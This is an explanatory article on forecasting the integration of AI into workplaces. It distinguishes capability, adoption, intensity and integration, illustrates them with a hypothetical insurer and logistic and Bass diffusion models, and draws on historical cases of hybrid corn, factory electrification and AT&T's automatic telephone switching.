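# Forecasting how AI enters everyday work, and why culture and economics make it hard

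## What it means to forecast the integration of AI into work

Forecasting the integration of artificial intelligence (AI) into work means estimating when, where and how far AI systems will become a regular part of how people do their jobs. Economists, sociologists and technology forecasters all study the subject, and they draw heavily on older research into how farmers adopted new seed and factories adopted electric motors. Such forecasts differ from the better-known forecasts of capability, meaning what AI systems can do under test conditions. Integration is a later stage, reached when a technology is a regular part of the work and people have rearranged the work around it. It can come years after capability, so a forecaster can be right about capability and badly wrong about integration.

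### From a test result to an economic effect

A hypothetical insurer employs 40 people to settle claims for burst pipes and storm damage. In January of year 0, a research group shows that an AI model reaches the same decision as an experienced handler on 95% of a set of old claims. The insurer can't use this capability yet because the model has no access to policy files, keeps no record for the regulator and cannot send a payment. A software company spends a year building those parts and has a product to sell in January of year 1.

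The insurer buys the product in January of year 3. Adoption is this decision by a person or organisation to start using a technology. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its reaching a stated level of use. For this firm, the lag is two years counted from when the product became available and three from the test result. For the whole insurance trade, the lag also depends on the level of use chosen, such as a tenth or half of insurers, so published lags with different starting points or levels are not comparable. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through its possible users, here every insurer with a claims desk. It often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

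Three months after the purchase, 30 of the 40 handlers use the tool, each for about two hours of a 40-hour week. Intensity of use is how much of the work an adopter does with a technology. It is low here, at about 60 of 1,600 hours a week, or just under 4 per cent. A survey of firms would still count this insurer as a full adopter, and a survey of its staff would put use at 75 per cent.

The insurer reaches integration in year 5, when it lets the system settle claims under £1,000 from first report to payment. It moves most handlers to large or disputed claims and has two handlers audit a sample of the automatic decisions. It also needs a new way to train juniors, who used to learn on the small claims. The economic effect comes last, when the cost of settling a claim falls. Whether the insurer then cuts staff, cuts premiums or keeps the difference depends on its competitors and on how many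 customers a lower premium would attract.

Much of the insurer's spending between years 3 and 5 goes beyond the software itself, to what economists call complementary investment. This is the spending on training, data, equipment and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. It matters especially for a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Each trade has to work out its own uses for such a technology, as the insurer must for handling storm claims.

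Dividing adoption into stages is an old idea. According to Costa's *The Deployment Wall* (2026), the sociologist Everett Rogers divided it into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation, and placed most failures in the last two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses four stages for AI: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation.

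Forecasters who treat the purchase of a tool as the end of adoption can overestimate or underestimate its use. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) compared the cumulative number of firms that had acquired a software tool with the cumulative number that had deployed it, and called the difference the assimilation gap. The gap was moderate for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages. It was very large for computer-aided software engineering tools, which many firms had bought but far fewer had deployed, so a forecast based on sales would have overestimated their use.

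Counting adopters can also hide growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. The product's output of text and code rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers by June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from organisations that a count of adopters would have shown as unchanged. OpenAI staff and paid contractors wrote the study, and output volume measures only how intensively firms use the product. A firm can generate a lot of text around a process without changing it. For this reason, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes AI use, defined as application in at least one business function, from AI integration, defined as a place in recurring processes.

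### Economic and cultural factors

The first economic factor is price, which a firm weighs against the wages of the people whose time the tool would save, so the same product can pay for itself in Zurich and lose money in Manila. Complementary investment may cost more than the licence, and the firm has to make it before seeing any savings. If an insurer is liable when the system refuses a valid claim, and cannot pass that cost to the software company, every automatic decision carries an expected loss. A firm may also have good reason to wait, since next year's product could be cheaper and better.

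Cultural factors are harder to quantify. Handlers may not trust a recommendation they cannot trace. Professional custom may require someone to visit a damaged house before judging the damage. Some customers and staff will object on moral grounds to a machine deciding whether a family gets money after a fire, however accurate the machine is. A department head whose standing depends on the department's size has little reason to redesign it. These factors overlap with the economic ones, because distrust adds the cost of paying someone to check every file, and large enough savings can gradually weaken a custom.

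### Why the later stages are harder to forecast

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were mostly close on tests of capability. They expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40 per cent, and it reached 40.7. Their largest miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. They did worse outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

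A stale starting figure explains only part of the revenue miss. Epoch AI calculates that an up-to-date figure and threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents assumed, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Two questions about society are weak evidence for a general rule, and the respondents were mostly newcomers to the field who expected rapid progress. Still, they guessed too low on revenue and too high on public concern, which being too optimistic or too cautious in general would not explain. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor describe a similar split in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the years to 2026 was strikingly accurate on the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded.

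One reason for the difference is that forecasters can draw a line through past scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, but have no such series for how work is rearranged. Even a good forecast of capability does not translate directly into a forecast of use. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers divide limited time and attention between their own tasks and supervising an AI tool. In the model, a small improvement in the tool can greatly change use among workers near the point where supervision becomes worthwhile, but changes nothing for workers further away. At the claims desk, a rise in accuracy from 95 to 97 per cent may have no effect as long as someone checks every file, but a further rise to 98 per cent might let the insurer stop checking.

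The later stages also depend on choices by the insurer's board, its handlers and perhaps their union, the regulator, the software company and the customers, and these choices influence one another. Attewell (1992), in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, argued that firms put off complex technology until they have the know-how to run it, so good information about a product is not enough to make them buy. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns and the fewest obstacles, so the first adopters are a poor sample of the rest. Staffing changes can also be a cause of AI adoption as well as a result, since a shortage of workers may prompt the investment.

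Even firms have had mixed success forecasting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares what American businesses told the Census Bureau about their expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. Adoption first grew more slowly than businesses expected, then faster, and recently about as expected. According to TechInformed's report on the paper, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. By the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. The average miss was under two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly by industry. This is a respectable record, but adoption six months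 ahead is about the easiest thing to forecast beyond AI capability itself.

AI adoption varies widely by country and industry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives rates ranging from over half of working-age people in Singapore to under a tenth in many poorer economies, and from 18 per cent in the American information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction. Differences in tasks explain only part of these gaps. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could in principle do or speed up, and two insurance claims desks with the same exposure can have very different prospects of adopting AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) links firms' adoption of generative AI to their earlier investment in remote work, including technical skills and the capacity to coordinate staff. An insurer that digitised its files in 2020 therefore has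 an advantage over one that kept them on paper.

Data on AI use at work are poor. An industrial robot does a fairly specific job and statisticians can count it, as Lee observes, but one AI model may be used for coding in one office and for letters in the next, and the usage logs are in private hands. Bengio and colleagues call occupation-level data on adoption scarce, particularly outside the United States. Definitions vary so much between official statistics and business surveys that *The Agentic Economy* advises against merging them into one index. A prediction that half of insurers will use AI by a given year could therefore be true according to one survey and false according to another. Forecasters also learn slowly from their mistakes because, as Lee notes, it may take several years before anyone can check a forecast about clerical work, and statisticians may then revise the figures.

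### Four conditions that must all hold

A small calculation shows what happens to a forecast when several things have to go right. Suppose that integration at the claims desk needs four conditions: technology that works, an acceptable price, legal permission and reorganised work. Suppose too that the waiting time for each follows an exponential distribution with a median of 2 years. Half of such conditions hold within 2 years, half of the remainder within the next 2, and so on. The probability that one of them holds by year t is 1 - 2^(-t/2). If the four are independent, the probability that all of them hold by year t is the product of four such terms:

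(1 - 2^(-t/2))^4

At 2 years, the probability that all four conditions are met is one half to the fourth power, or 1 in 16. It reaches one half at about 5.3 years. The 90th percentile, the date by which nine such desks in ten would be ready, is about 6.6 years for a single condition and about 10.5 for all four. A forecaster who estimates each condition sensibly but reports 2 years for the whole underestimates the median by a factor of more than two.

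The wait depends on how the four conditions are correlated. If they always arrived together, the wait would be only as long as for a single condition. If falling prices always came with better technology, and reorganisation always came with legal permission, the desk would in effect be waiting for two conditions, with a median of 3.5 years. Negative correlation, as when a more powerful system makes the regulator more hesitant, lengthens the wait only slightly. After 6 years each condition has a 1 in 8 chance of still being absent, so the chance that at least one is absent is at most 4 in 8, and the median wait is at most 6 years. The wait grows much more if work on each condition begins only once the previous one holds, because the four waits then add up.

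| Conditions, each with a median wait of 2 years | Median wait for all (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|
| One condition, or four that arrive together | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Two independent pairs | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Four independent conditions | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Four conditions, one after another | 10.6 | 19.3 |

If the technology already works and the other three conditions remain independent, the median falls only from 5.3 years to about 4.6. The 2-year figure is invented, and real waits need not be exponential, since a law may take effect on a fixed date. Costa applies similar reasoning to whether AI projects succeed at all, using a model with six gates that each stop some of the projects reaching them, so that few get through. The rates in that model are also illustrative, and Costa works for a company that sells deployment services.

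### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI at work can affect what it predicts, because the people whose decisions it concerns may read it and act on it. If an insurer's board reads that its rivals will soon automate small claims, it may hurry to do the same, which helps the forecast come true. A union that reads the same forecast may negotiate a clause against automatic settlement, which makes that outcome less likely.

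Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested part of this in an experiment with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. Participants guessed what share of the core work in four tax occupations a machine could do. Three of four randomly assigned groups then saw expert estimates beside their own guesses. The estimates ranged from 57 per cent for auditors to 100 per cent for tax clerks, and participants had guessed lower. Those who saw the estimates revised their beliefs upwards, reported more plans for training and became more open to adopting AI. Their hiring and firing plans did not change, and neither did the vacancies they advertised. The estimates were a weaker treatment than a real forecast, because they described technical feasibility and gave no date for adoption, and most of the outcomes measured were intentions.

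Financial markets may also react to forecasts. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional account of 2028, in which AI agents had replaced large numbers of office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the story had partly caused that week's fall in share prices, though explanations of a single week's trading are always doubtful. Firms, workers and investors have to act on some view of the future, and Lee argues that without careful forecasts they will use sensational ones. Such reactions also make forecasts harder to score later. If a forecast of automatic settlement leads a regulator to forbid it, the forecast will turn out wrong, even if it was reasonable when it was made.

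## Hybrid corn: profit, custom and the S-shaped curve

American farmers began planting hybrid corn in quantity in the early 1930s, and within a generation it had almost entirely replaced the older seed. Its share of the nation's corn acreage rose from about 0.1 per cent in 1933 to 96.3 per cent in 1960 (Sutch, 2011, *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*). Much of the study of diffusion grew out of this case, and economists and sociologists first disputed here whether profit or custom determines how fast a new technology spreads.

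Breeders make hybrid seed by inbreeding separate lines of corn for several generations and then crossing them. The cross yields more than open-pollinated corn, which is pollinated by the wind in the field. The advantage drops sharply in the next generation, so farmers who used to save seed from their own crop have to buy new seed every year. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut experiment station found a way to produce the seed cheaply, by crossing two hybrids. Even then, breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region to suit its growing season and pests.

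In March 1925 Henry A. Wallace, a farm editor who founded a hybrid seed company the following year, wrote of the coming revolution: "I am certain that it will come within 10 or 15 years." The economist Zvi Griliches quotes this early forecast in his dissertation, *Hybrid Corn* (1957). It was rather good for Iowa, where farmers planted hybrids on 6 per cent of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940. It suited Alabama much less well, because hybrids took off there only in the late 1940s. Wallace also had a stake in the outcome, since he sold the seed and from 1933 promoted it as Secretary of Agriculture.

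### Two communities in Iowa

Administrators at Iowa State, the state's agricultural college, worried that farmers were adopting the seed too slowly, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Bryce Ryan and Neal C. Gross* (2016). Ryan, a sociologist there, got funding for a study. He assigned his assistant Gross to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Their 1943 article analysed 259 farmers, all but two of whom had planted hybrids by 1941.

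Whether this was slow depends on when one starts counting. Iowa State University counts about 13 years from commercial release to complete adoption in the state. In their fuller bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross called the spread extremely rapid compared with that of other scientifically approved practices. Yet some farmers used the seed ten or more years before others.

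Lack of information explains little of that gap. According to Everett Rogers' later account, the average farmer adopted about nine years after first hearing of the seed, and took three or four years to go from a first trial plot to planting all his corn with hybrids. Farmers usually first heard of the seed from salesmen, but neighbours did more to persuade them. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used Ryan's data to show that first-time users planted hybrids on only a small part of their land until very late in the seed's spread, when newcomers planted a larger share. By then they could see the results of several years of their neighbours' harvests.

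Ryan and Gross also found that younger and better-educated farmers adopted the seed sooner. The study relied on farmers' memories of decisions up to 14 years old, a weakness that probably does not invalidate the findings, because the purchase was so memorable. A more serious limit is that both communities were in the heart of the Corn Belt. Everyone interviewed could expect broadly similar gains from the seed, so the study could show who adopted first but not how much the size of the gain mattered.

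### Start, slope and ceiling

Griliches wanted to know why Iowa was so far ahead of Alabama. He took the share of corn acreage under hybrids, year by year, in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted a logistic curve to each series:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(-(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share in year t, K is the ceiling at which use settles, b sets how fast use grows and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth at any moment equals bP(K - P)/K, so it depends both on how many acres already have the seed and on how many are left to convert. This makes the curve S-shaped and steepest at half the ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line, ln(P/(K - P)) = a + bt, which Griliches could fit by hand.

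We can also use the line to calculate how long the climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes. Its left-hand side rises from about -2.2 to about 2.2 over that range, a difference of 4.39, so the climb takes 4.39/b years. The table applies this formula to some of Griliches's estimates.

| State | Start (10% of ceiling) | Slope b | Ceiling K | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
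| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 91% | 6.4 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Griliches attributed the date when each area started planting hybrid corn to the seed firms. Nobody could sell southern farmers a satisfactory hybrid before the mid-1940s, which makes them look backward on a national chart. Firms went first to places with a lot of corn per square mile, where a salesman could call on each farm and expect a decent order. This would explain why a Connecticut invention became a business in Iowa. The correlation between a state's start date and its density of corn was only -0.44. It strengthened to -0.82 when Griliches grouped districts by the year they started, but grouping by the outcome averages away much of the scatter. Seed company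 executives also told him that market size guided them, which is at least as persuasive as the correlations.

The slope depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Breeders thought hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 per cent almost everywhere. That meant six to eight more bushels an acre on land that yielded 40, but only three or four on land that yielded 20, though the seed cost about the same. A large difference is also easier to notice in a trial plot. Griliches found that the old yield and the corn acreage per farm together accounted for 61 to 69 per cent of the variation in slopes. That is impressive for two variables, but the measurement of profit was shaky, because spot checks showed no relationship among his three sets of figures on how far hybrids outyielded the old seed.

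The ceiling was lower where many farmers had little reason ever to switch. A farmer who grew corn on his worst land to feed a cow and a few chickens had no use for a bigger crop and no market for the surplus. The same two variables explained 71 per cent of the variation in ceilings between states.

The curves fitted almost too well, partly because of how the government compiled the data. Officials in Washington told the state statisticians who estimated hybrid acreage, "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." But Griliches read through their correspondence and concluded that the statisticians had mostly relied on farmers' replies.

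### The dispute with the sociologists

Griliches believed that over the long run and across regions, sociological factors such as education and social standing "tend to cancel themselves out". He added an index of living standards to his regressions by state, and it made no significant difference. But he conceded that in the United States poor people and poor corn were found in the same places, so his data could hardly separate their effects. He also remarked that with a little ingenuity he could redefine 90 per cent of the sociological variables as economic ones.

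The argument moved to the journal *Rural Sociology*. In 1959 Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus pointed to hybrid sorghum in Kansas, which had spread faster where farmers were already used to hybrid corn than where the expected profit from sorghum was higher. They called this fit with familiar practice "congruence". Griliches replied that congruence versus profitability was a false dichotomy. In 1961 Eugene Havens and Everett Rogers argued that interaction, meaning the influence of adopters on other farmers, was important. Griliches called that another false dichotomy.

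Griliches was right that the explanations are compatible. A farmer who has grown hybrid corn needs less proof that hybrid sorghum will pay, and he gets that proof from a neighbour's field. Griliches's account of the curve's slope assumed that farmers need time to learn whether a new seed is better. But if everything that speeds up learning counts as profitability, the claim that profit sets the pace becomes very hard to refute. He went further and predicted that wherever farmers seemed to resist a profitable change, closer study would show that the change had not been so profitable.

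Ryan and Gross compared neighbours who faced similar profits, so their evidence could show little about the effect of profit. Griliches compared regional averages, which hide differences between neighbours. He showed that profit explains much of why some regions adopted hybrid corn faster than others. The sociologists showed that profit does not explain who adopts first within a region, or how people come to believe in the profit. For the insurer with the claims desk, Griliches's finding matters more to a forecast for the whole trade, and the sociologists' finding matters more to a forecast for one office.

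Sutch later questioned whether profit explains even the first plantings. In Iowa's official yield tests from 1926 to 1933, hybrids beat open-pollinated corn by 9.3 per cent on average, and by only 7 per cent in the district that adopted first. Hybrid seed cost about $6 a bushel, and a bushel planted three acres, so the seed cost about $2 an acre. With corn selling at 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed more than six extra bushels an acre to recover that cost, but a typical farmer could expect fewer than four.

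Sutch credits the early sales to promotion by Wallace's department and to the salesmen of Wallace's company. The salesmen offered hesitant farmers free seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. They usually made this offer to one farmer on each lane so that the neighbors would see the result. During the drought of 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa, according to the president of one seed company. The next year, the hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21.2 percentage points.

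Sutch's account is a useful corrective to Griliches, who had little to say about the first few years because he dropped all observations below 5 per cent of the ceiling. The drought's contribution is less certain. Iowa had already passed 10 per cent at the spring planting of 1936, before the crop failed, and Griliches's curve for the state rises by about 17 points from 1936 to 1937, so adoption might have risen quickly without the drought. But he fitted the curve to data that included the years after the drought, so it can't settle the question. The offer of free seed changed the economics as well as the information, because a farmer who paid only if his yield rose could hardly lose.

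### What the curve can forecast

A logistic curve is most useful when the forecaster has a good idea of the ceiling and can estimate the slope from a similar place. All nine of Iowa's districts had slopes between 1.00 and 1.25, so the climb took 3.5 to 4.4 years. Someone who had watched the first few districts could have forecast the rest quite well, but would have been badly wrong about Tennessee, where the climb took three times as long.

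Combining places that start adopting at different times also stretches the curve, so adoption can look slow nationally even when it is fast in many places. Missouri's statewide slope was 0.57, though its three northern districts had slopes of about 1.15 to 1.19.

The ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to estimate. Suppose a forecaster is tracking a new tool whose use will settle at either 20 per cent of firms (a = -4.60, b = 0.732) or 90 per cent (a = -6.11, b = 0.70).

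| Year | Use if the ceiling is 20% | Use if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 0.41% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| 8 | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 18.8% | 63.8% |

Through year 4 the two curves differ by at most about 0.06 of a percentage point. A random survey of 1,000 firms has a standard error of about half a point when use is 3 per cent, so it cannot distinguish them. Even in year 5 the gap is smaller than the standard error. The forecaster has nearly the same data in both cases, yet four years later use is either about 16 per cent or about 34 per cent. Better surveys help a little, but most of the information about the ceiling comes from the bend in the curve, which appears later.

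Griliches avoided this problem by estimating the ceilings in retrospect. He tried different values for each ceiling on special graph paper until the points appeared to fall on a straight line. His data covered the whole rise in adoption for most of the Corn Belt, but only part of it for the South, so his estimates there were less secure. In 1957 he put the ceiling at 53 per cent in Louisiana and 60 per cent in Mississippi and South Carolina. By 1960 he expected the South as a whole to settle at 70 to 80 per cent.

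Ceilings can also move as the product changes. Meyers and Rhode (2021) report in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* that hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as the old seed in the late 1930s and about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. Successive hybrids also yielded more. Growing sales paid for much of the research behind them, so adoption improved the product. Griliches later named rising relative yields and falling prices as major reasons hybrid corn spread, although his original curves left both out.

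Using the logistic curve is an assumption. Metcalfe (2005) notes that a family of S-curves can fit diffusion data well. One of them, the Gompertz curve, is steepest at about 37 per cent of its ceiling, while the logistic is steepest at 50 per cent. If growth peaks when 30 per cent of firms use a tool, the logistic implies a ceiling of 60 per cent and the Gompertz curve one of about 82 per cent.

Hybrid corn was also unusually easy to adopt. A farmer could use the same planter and hired hands to test it on a corner of one field, and see the result by autumn. Griliches warned that his approach might work less well for changes that require large investments. Manufacturers took far longer to reorganize their factories around electric motors than farmers took to adopt hybrid corn.

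### The Bass model

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, separated two reasons for buying something new. Some people buy independently of what others do, and some buy because others already have. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, the model is:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 - F)

The coefficient p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. With p at zero, the model reduces to the logistic, which cannot explain the first purchase. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, sales peak after 6.2 years, when 46 per cent of eventual buyers have bought. Doubling p brings the peak forward to 4.2 years, so a small early error in estimating p changes the forecast considerably.

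Falling prices can produce the same S-shaped curve as people copying one another, and so can differences in how much buyers stand to gain, so a high estimate of q does not prove copying. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption* (2008), Sutch cites the economic historian Paul David's related point that contagion between neighbours is only one of many models consistent with the data on hybrid corn.

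Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products* reports that the pattern has recurred across many products and countries. This is encouraging evidence for the S-shaped curve, although products that fail early rarely leave enough data to fit one.

Forecasting before the peak is harder. In a 1990 review with Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller, Bass conceded that by the time there are enough observations to estimate his model reliably, it is too late to use it for forecasting. In 1997 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that estimates from short series are also biased, with the ceiling too low, often close to the level of use already reached, and imitation too strong. Part of the problem may be that the model treats all buyers as one population. According to the textbook chapter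 *Market Entry and Diffusion*, Van den Bulte and Joshi found in 2007 that the estimates can drift systematically if some buyers act independently and the rest follow them.

A forecaster who fits the model while use is still climbing fast will therefore tend to predict that the climb is nearly over. The usual remedy is to estimate the ceiling separately, for example by counting the firms that could profitably use the product, and to use the early data only to estimate the speed.

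## Electric motors and telephone exchanges: waiting for work to be redesigned

Iowa's farmers took about four years to raise their use of hybrid corn from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual maximum. American manufacturers took about 30 years to do the same with electric motors, and the telephone company AT&T replaced its last local operators 89 years after the invention of the automatic switch. Unlike farmers with new seed, factory owners who bought motors and telephone managers who bought switches gained little until a lot of other work had changed too.

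### From one shaft to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove all the machines. It turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only one lathe was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how manufacturers got rid of this system and is based largely on what engineers told one another at technical meetings.

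Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Many early adopters put a large motor where the steam engine or water wheel had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but the weaving rooms stayed as they were. The motor still had to turn the shafts, which alone could take between a third and three-quarters of an engine's power.

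Even large energy savings would have cut costs very little. Fuel or purchased electricity was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so halving the energy bill would have cut total costs by 1.5 per cent for a factory at the top of that range.

The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's Schenectady works used 43 motors this way by 1892. A foreman could stop one department without stopping the others, and an architect could put departments in separate wings because no central shaft had to reach them. Factories that switched from steam to group drive typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. Many also paid less for fire insurance because their walls and floors no longer needed belt holes, which could let a fire spread.

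Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less far, and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without enlarging its building. But unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. It usually cost more to install, and its main return came from higher output.

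Engineers understood this early. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that unit drive would "soon be adopted for even very small machines." Unit drive did spread, but it became the most common form of electric drive only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric wrote that it was often hard to say whether group or unit drive was better.

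Part of the delay was technical. Toolmakers built their machines with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend. Power supply was another difficulty. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought most of it from utilities. Some utilities also helped manufacturers with the redesign. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent them motors and did the engineering and installation free of charge.

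### When productivity rose

Devine's figures show how long factories had been electrifying before productivity took off. Both productivity indexes in the table equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

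If the electric share followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the first and last rows imply a slope of about 0.14. The formula used for hybrid corn then gives 31 years for the climb from 10 to 90 per cent. Output per hour grew by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1919, while the electric share rose by nearly 50 percentage points. In the following decade, output per hour grew by 5.6 per cent a year, although the electric share rose by only 25 points.

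The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", when economists were puzzled that firms had bought so many computers and productivity had grown so little. History News Network's summary of the paper says that generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but that in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David's explanation was that owners had little reason to scrap old plants that still worked. The gains began to show in the early 1920s, when motors supplied only about half of factories' mechanical power.

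The timing fits David's account, but other things changed after the First World War. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, notes that David and a later study attributed between a quarter and half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electrification, which would leave at least half to other causes.

### What happened inside the mills

National totals cannot show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that became more productive. Damron collected reports from 1905 to 1926 on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, during which time the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Output per worker rose by about 10 per cent in mills that switched, relative to those that did not. That is a solid gain, but well below the 20 or 30 per cent that Crocker passed on to fellow enthusiasts in 1901.

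Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10 per cent more per worker than mills without it. For mills that combined electricity with steam or water power, the advantage was about 1 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits David's account, but the comparison is between different mills, and the all-electric ones may have been newer or better designed in other ways. The reports also did not record where the machines stood, so Damron infers that mills gained by rearranging them, because extra spindles and horsepower explain little of the increase.

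The choices of new mills are more convincing evidence that old buildings and machinery kept owners from switching to electricity. The great majority of new mills that opened after 1915 used electricity from the start, while many established ones kept their steam engines. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. By 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 per cent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

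In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues challenge the idea that redesign was slow. They compared industries that had always needed a lot of power with those that had needed little, in large urban counties with and without a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres. Near the plants, productivity in the power-intensive industries was already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920 it had grown about 10 per cent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use than in one at the 25th. Firms near the plants also bought more equipment and changed their mix of occupations within about ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag.

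In most of the country, therefore, the binding constraint may have been the lack of cheap power. A binding constraint is the one condition that currently holds integration back, so relaxing the others changes little. David's account is still partly right, since factories near the dams did reorganise, and they may have needed most of a decade to do it. The census tables are mostly ten years apart, so they cannot date the change more closely, and they do not distinguish group drive from unit drive. But someone who assumed a factory needs 30 years to adapt would have been far too pessimistic about a new mill close to a dam. As with Missouri's corn, some places changed much faster than the overall figures suggest.

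### AT&T and the automatic switch

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that did the switching. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service had reached 32 per cent of its system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. That year, a speaker at Congressional hearings predicted complete mechanisation "in a few years". The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

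Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose AT&T partly because the usual reasons for slow adoption did not apply. It had capital and capable managers, made its own equipment and knew all about the new switches. Some of the delay in the first 30 years was still technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company did not begin advising its regional subsidiaries to install it until 1917, and then only for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. The figure of nearly 90 years therefore includes a long period in which the equipment was not yet good enough.

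Besides connecting calls, the operator timed them and wrote the tickets the company used to prepare its bills. She helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line, and other operators looked up numbers. When AT&T removed operators from local calls, it had to find another way to do each of these things.

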